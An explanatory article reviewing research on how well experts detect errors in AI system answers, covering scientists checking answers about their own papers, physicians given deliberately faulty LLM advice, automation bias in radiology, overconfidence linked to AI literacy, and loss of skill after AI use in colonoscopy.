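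Omissions in an AI system's reply are much easier to find with a list of what the reply should contain. The leaflet in a packet of aspirin lists other medicines to ask a pharmacist about, so comparing a reply about aspirin with the leaflet would probably show whether the reply had left any out. Someone with the relevant expertise already knows much of what would be on such a list.

### What scientists notice about their own papers

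In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026), ten scientists and engineers each wrote 12 questions about three of their own papers. A system built on Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from 2023, searched the papers and answered the questions. The participants then read the answers for the first time and said aloud what was wrong with them.

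All ten scientists noticed places where the system had misinterpreted a paper, and eight noticed that it had missed a main point. Some of the mistakes would be hard for an outsider to see. One scientist asked what a diffractive optic is, and the system said that it works through reflection, refraction, absorption and diffraction. Such a device works only through diffraction, but the answer sounds knowledgeable. When the same scientist asked how diffractive optics are made, the system instead described their properties and uses, and most of what it said was true.

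The scientists were much worse at noticing invented details in citations, such as authors' names and page numbers. Only one of the ten did so unprompted. When they later worked through a checklist of 34 questions about possible errors, eight found such details according to the paper's table, though its text names only five. Some of the improvement may have come from reading the answers a second time. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that the scientists didn't know models commonly invent citations, and that checking them was a burden in a time-limited session. The checklist made up for inexperience with AI rather than a lack of scientific knowledge, but the scientists found it tiring to use.

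An earlier stage of the project compared domain expertise with AI expertise more directly. Scientists on the research team and a specialist in language models each labelled the errors in the same 68 answers. They produced 49 different labels. Both used 20 of these, the scientists alone used 15 and the specialist alone used 14. One answer described the trial run of a set of microphones but left out the main test. The specialist said the answer lacked crucial information, while the scientist could name the missing test and explain that it had provided most of the lessons for improving the equipment. The results suggest that the two kinds of expertise draw attention to different things, though counts of labels don't show who found more errors.

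Martin-Boyle and colleagues sorted the errors into 20 patterns in seven categories, including incorrect answers, incomplete answers and failures to combine several papers. A newer model would probably make fewer of these errors. Few people know any subject as well as authors know their own papers, so having authors check answers about their own work is close to the best possible case for detecting errors.

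### Planted errors in a teaching study

Researchers can plant errors in an AI system's output and measure how many of them people with relevant experience catch. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) recruited 12 people with university degrees and teaching experience to rate 12 teaching videos. The participants scored ten aspects of each video, including factual accuracy and pacing, from 1 to 5. They then saw an AI system's scores and reasons, said how far they agreed, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points, which left 26 usable planted errors. Participants knew that the system could be wrong, but not that the researchers had planted errors.

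Participants disagreed with 44% of the planted scores and with 10% of the scores that were about right. They caught 29% of the errors that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. Treating their answers as a choice to accept or reject each score gives an AUC of 0.67. Dong and colleagues report 0.77 using all five levels of agreement. Both figures are higher than most of those for non-experts, but the task was also easier in some ways, because participants had already formed their own opinion of each video and the researchers had excluded errors that required knowledge from outside the video.

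A false alarm rate of 10% is more of a problem when errors are rare. In this study, about a quarter of the scores used to measure detection were planted errors, which implies that roughly 59% of the participants' objections were justified. If only 5% of the scores had been wrong, about 19% of their objections would have been justified at the same detection and false alarm rates. An expert checking a good system may therefore spend most of their time investigating answers that turn out to be right.

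Participants often noticed an error without changing their own rating. They revised 21% of their ratings where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% where it was about right. Someone who rejects a bad score should usually keep their own. Leaving their rating unchanged would be a failure only if their job were to correct the system's output and they let the mistake stand.

Teaching experience didn't always help participants judge whether a video's content was correct, even when they could judge how well it taught. The narrator of one video about cell division said that DNA is copied during a stage called prophase I, when it is copied earlier, during interphase. In their first ratings, all 12 participants accepted the explanation as essentially correct, though one commented that they didn't know enough to judge it. The AI system, which ran on Gemini 3 Flash, flagged the mistake.

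### When doctors receive faulty advice

Doctors have the relevant knowledge, but a wrong suggestion can still mislead them. *Trust or Verify* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan for a randomised trial in Pakistan, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* gives the results. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. Half received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

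According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. The physicians with faulty recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning and the others scored 84.9%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. If all of that difference came from the three faulty cases, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower. The course didn't fully protect the physicians, but because all of them had taken it, we can't tell from this trial whether it helped.

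A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), tested whether warnings would help. All 72 AI-trained physicians received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 for six cases, with serious errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating averaged from three other language models and shown with a coloured traffic light. Physicians with these warnings scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The benefit could be smaller in practice, because other models may spot a planted error more easily than one they would make themselves.

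Experience helps doctors resist wrong advice, at least when reading X-rays. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of research on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was a new AI product. The suggestions were wrong for 12 of the last 40 images.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
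|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the system's suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the inexperienced ones to be right, but they were still wrong more than half the time. All three groups did about equally well when the suggestions were right, so a hospital that watched them only with a reliable system would not have seen the difference. The system was simulated and was not a chatbot, so these results are weak evidence of how often doctors would follow a chatbot's mistakes.

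Citations can also make doctors more likely to accept a wrong answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology physicians answer multiple-choice questions, then showed them answers with citations from CORA, a system running on Llama 4 Scout. The physicians judged whether each citation supported CORA's answer and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in 48 cases, a physician began with the right answer and CORA gave a wrong one. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the citations supported CORA's, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

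Chanda and colleagues did not assign the citations at random, so they can't show that the citations changed the physicians' minds. Physicians who already found an answer persuasive may have read its sources more generously, or the wrong answers that seemed to have support may have been on harder questions. By the study's counts, CORA was right in about 87.5% of the cases, so the physicians would have scored higher if they had accepted all of its answers. Their knowledge let them reject some wrong answers, but rejecting right ones lowered their score by more.

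### Whether knowing about AI helps

The course on AI did not fully protect the physicians in Pakistan, and some evidence suggests that people who feel knowledgeable about AI are too confident when they use it. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) had 246 people solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test with help from GPT-4o. On average, participants solved 13.0 problems but thought they had solved 16.5. GPT-4o alone averaged 13.65. People in an earlier study solved 9.5 without AI, so the help probably improved participants' scores.

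Participants also rated their own knowledge of AI. Those who claimed more technical understanding overestimated their scores slightly more (a correlation of 0.21). Their confidence was no better than other participants' at separating right answers from wrong ones. AUC, which measures this separation, averaged 0.62 and was not significantly related to any of the three measures of AI literacy. Fernandes and colleagues report similar results from a second study of 452 people, who could earn money by judging their own performance accurately.

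In Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, says that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". However, the correlation between the two was 0.21, which accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people and doesn't show that learning about AI caused the overconfidence. The questionnaire asked people how much they thought they knew, so people who are confident about everything would score highly on it and also overestimate their results. Logic problems are also a poor test of what experience with AI is most useful for, such as spotting invented references.

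Teaching people about AI has had mixed results in studies. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that lessons on AI improved how students regulated their use of a language model in a science task. It also cites a 2025 preprint, co-written by Aru, which found that a short course did not reduce overreliance on ChatGPT's incorrect recommendations. Specific instructions, such as looking up every reference, may help more than general knowledge of how neural networks work, because that knowledge may not tell a person what to do with an answer.

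### Outside one's own field

An expert in one subject is often a non-expert in another. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne uses the term "epistemic trespassing" for experts passing judgment in fields where they lack expertise. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, who won a Nobel Prize for chemistry and later promoted large doses of vitamin C against the views of medical researchers. Ballantyne argues that trespassers usually lack the other field's evidence, or the skills to assess it, and often don't realise it. People can need some of the missing knowledge to notice that they lack it.

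Some skills carry over to other subjects. An engineer who reads the reply about aspirin can see that a drop from 4% to 3% is not a halving, and a historian will know how to trace a reference. In almost any subject, a statistician may see that a trial was too small. Knowledge of current practice and of what an answer should include carries over much less, so the engineer has no more reason to think of sertraline than anyone else without medical training.

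Confidence may carry over to unfamiliar material more easily than skill does. In experiments published in 2015, Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and David Dunning asked people how familiar they were with financial terms, including invented ones such as "annualized credit". People who considered themselves knowledgeable about personal finance were more likely to claim to know the invented terms. Chatbot users who consider themselves knowledgeable about a subject may likewise accept terms the chatbot has invented.

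Readers can gauge whether they know enough to judge a chatbot's answer by writing down what a good answer should cover before they read it. A pharmacist could quickly do this for a question about aspirin, but might manage only a line or two for one about employment law. A short list suggests that the reader is a non-expert on that question and should not count on noticing an omission. Readers can also compare the list with the answer, though someone who is confident outside their own field could still write a long and mistaken list.

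### Losing the skill to check

People who rely too much on an AI system may lose the ability to catch its mistakes, even in their own field. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes research linking heavy or unreflective AI use to weaker monitoring of one's own thinking. But the review looked only for negative effects, so it can't show how common they are or whether benefits outweigh them.

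The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and an AI system can mark possible growths on the screen. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced such a system. Before its introduction, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, the rate was 22.4% when they worked without the system.

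The study was observational and compared different patients at different times, so changes in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain some of the fall. *Ethical and Legal Implications of Implementing AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* says it is uncertain whether the fall reflects changes in where doctors look or how they focus. A doctor who has got used to waiting for a marker on the screen may still know what an adenoma looks like. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* notes that there is still little evidence on whether these systems make doctors better or worse over time. The study gives a reason to look for a similar loss among people who use chatbots, but it can't be used to estimate the size of that loss, because spotting growths on a screen is very different from judging a written answer.

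Some loss of skill might be acceptable if the system improved enough. Let *e* be the share of a system's answers that are wrong and *d* the share of those errors that an expert catches. The share of answers with an error that gets through is

$$e\,(1-d)$$

If the system is wrong 5% of the time and the expert catches 44% of its errors, 2.8% of the answers are errors the expert misses. If a new version is wrong only 4% of the time, the expert could catch as few as 30% of its errors without this share rising. This calculation leaves out the times when the system is unavailable and the expert has to work alone.

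People who use an AI system while still learning a subject may never learn to check its answers. Fernandes and colleagues cite a study by Bastani and colleagues in which students did 48% better at mathematics while they had ChatGPT, but 17% worse than other students in a later exam. Students given a version that offered hints instead of answers largely avoided this loss. A trainee who tries a problem before asking for help may therefore still learn enough to check the system's answers later.
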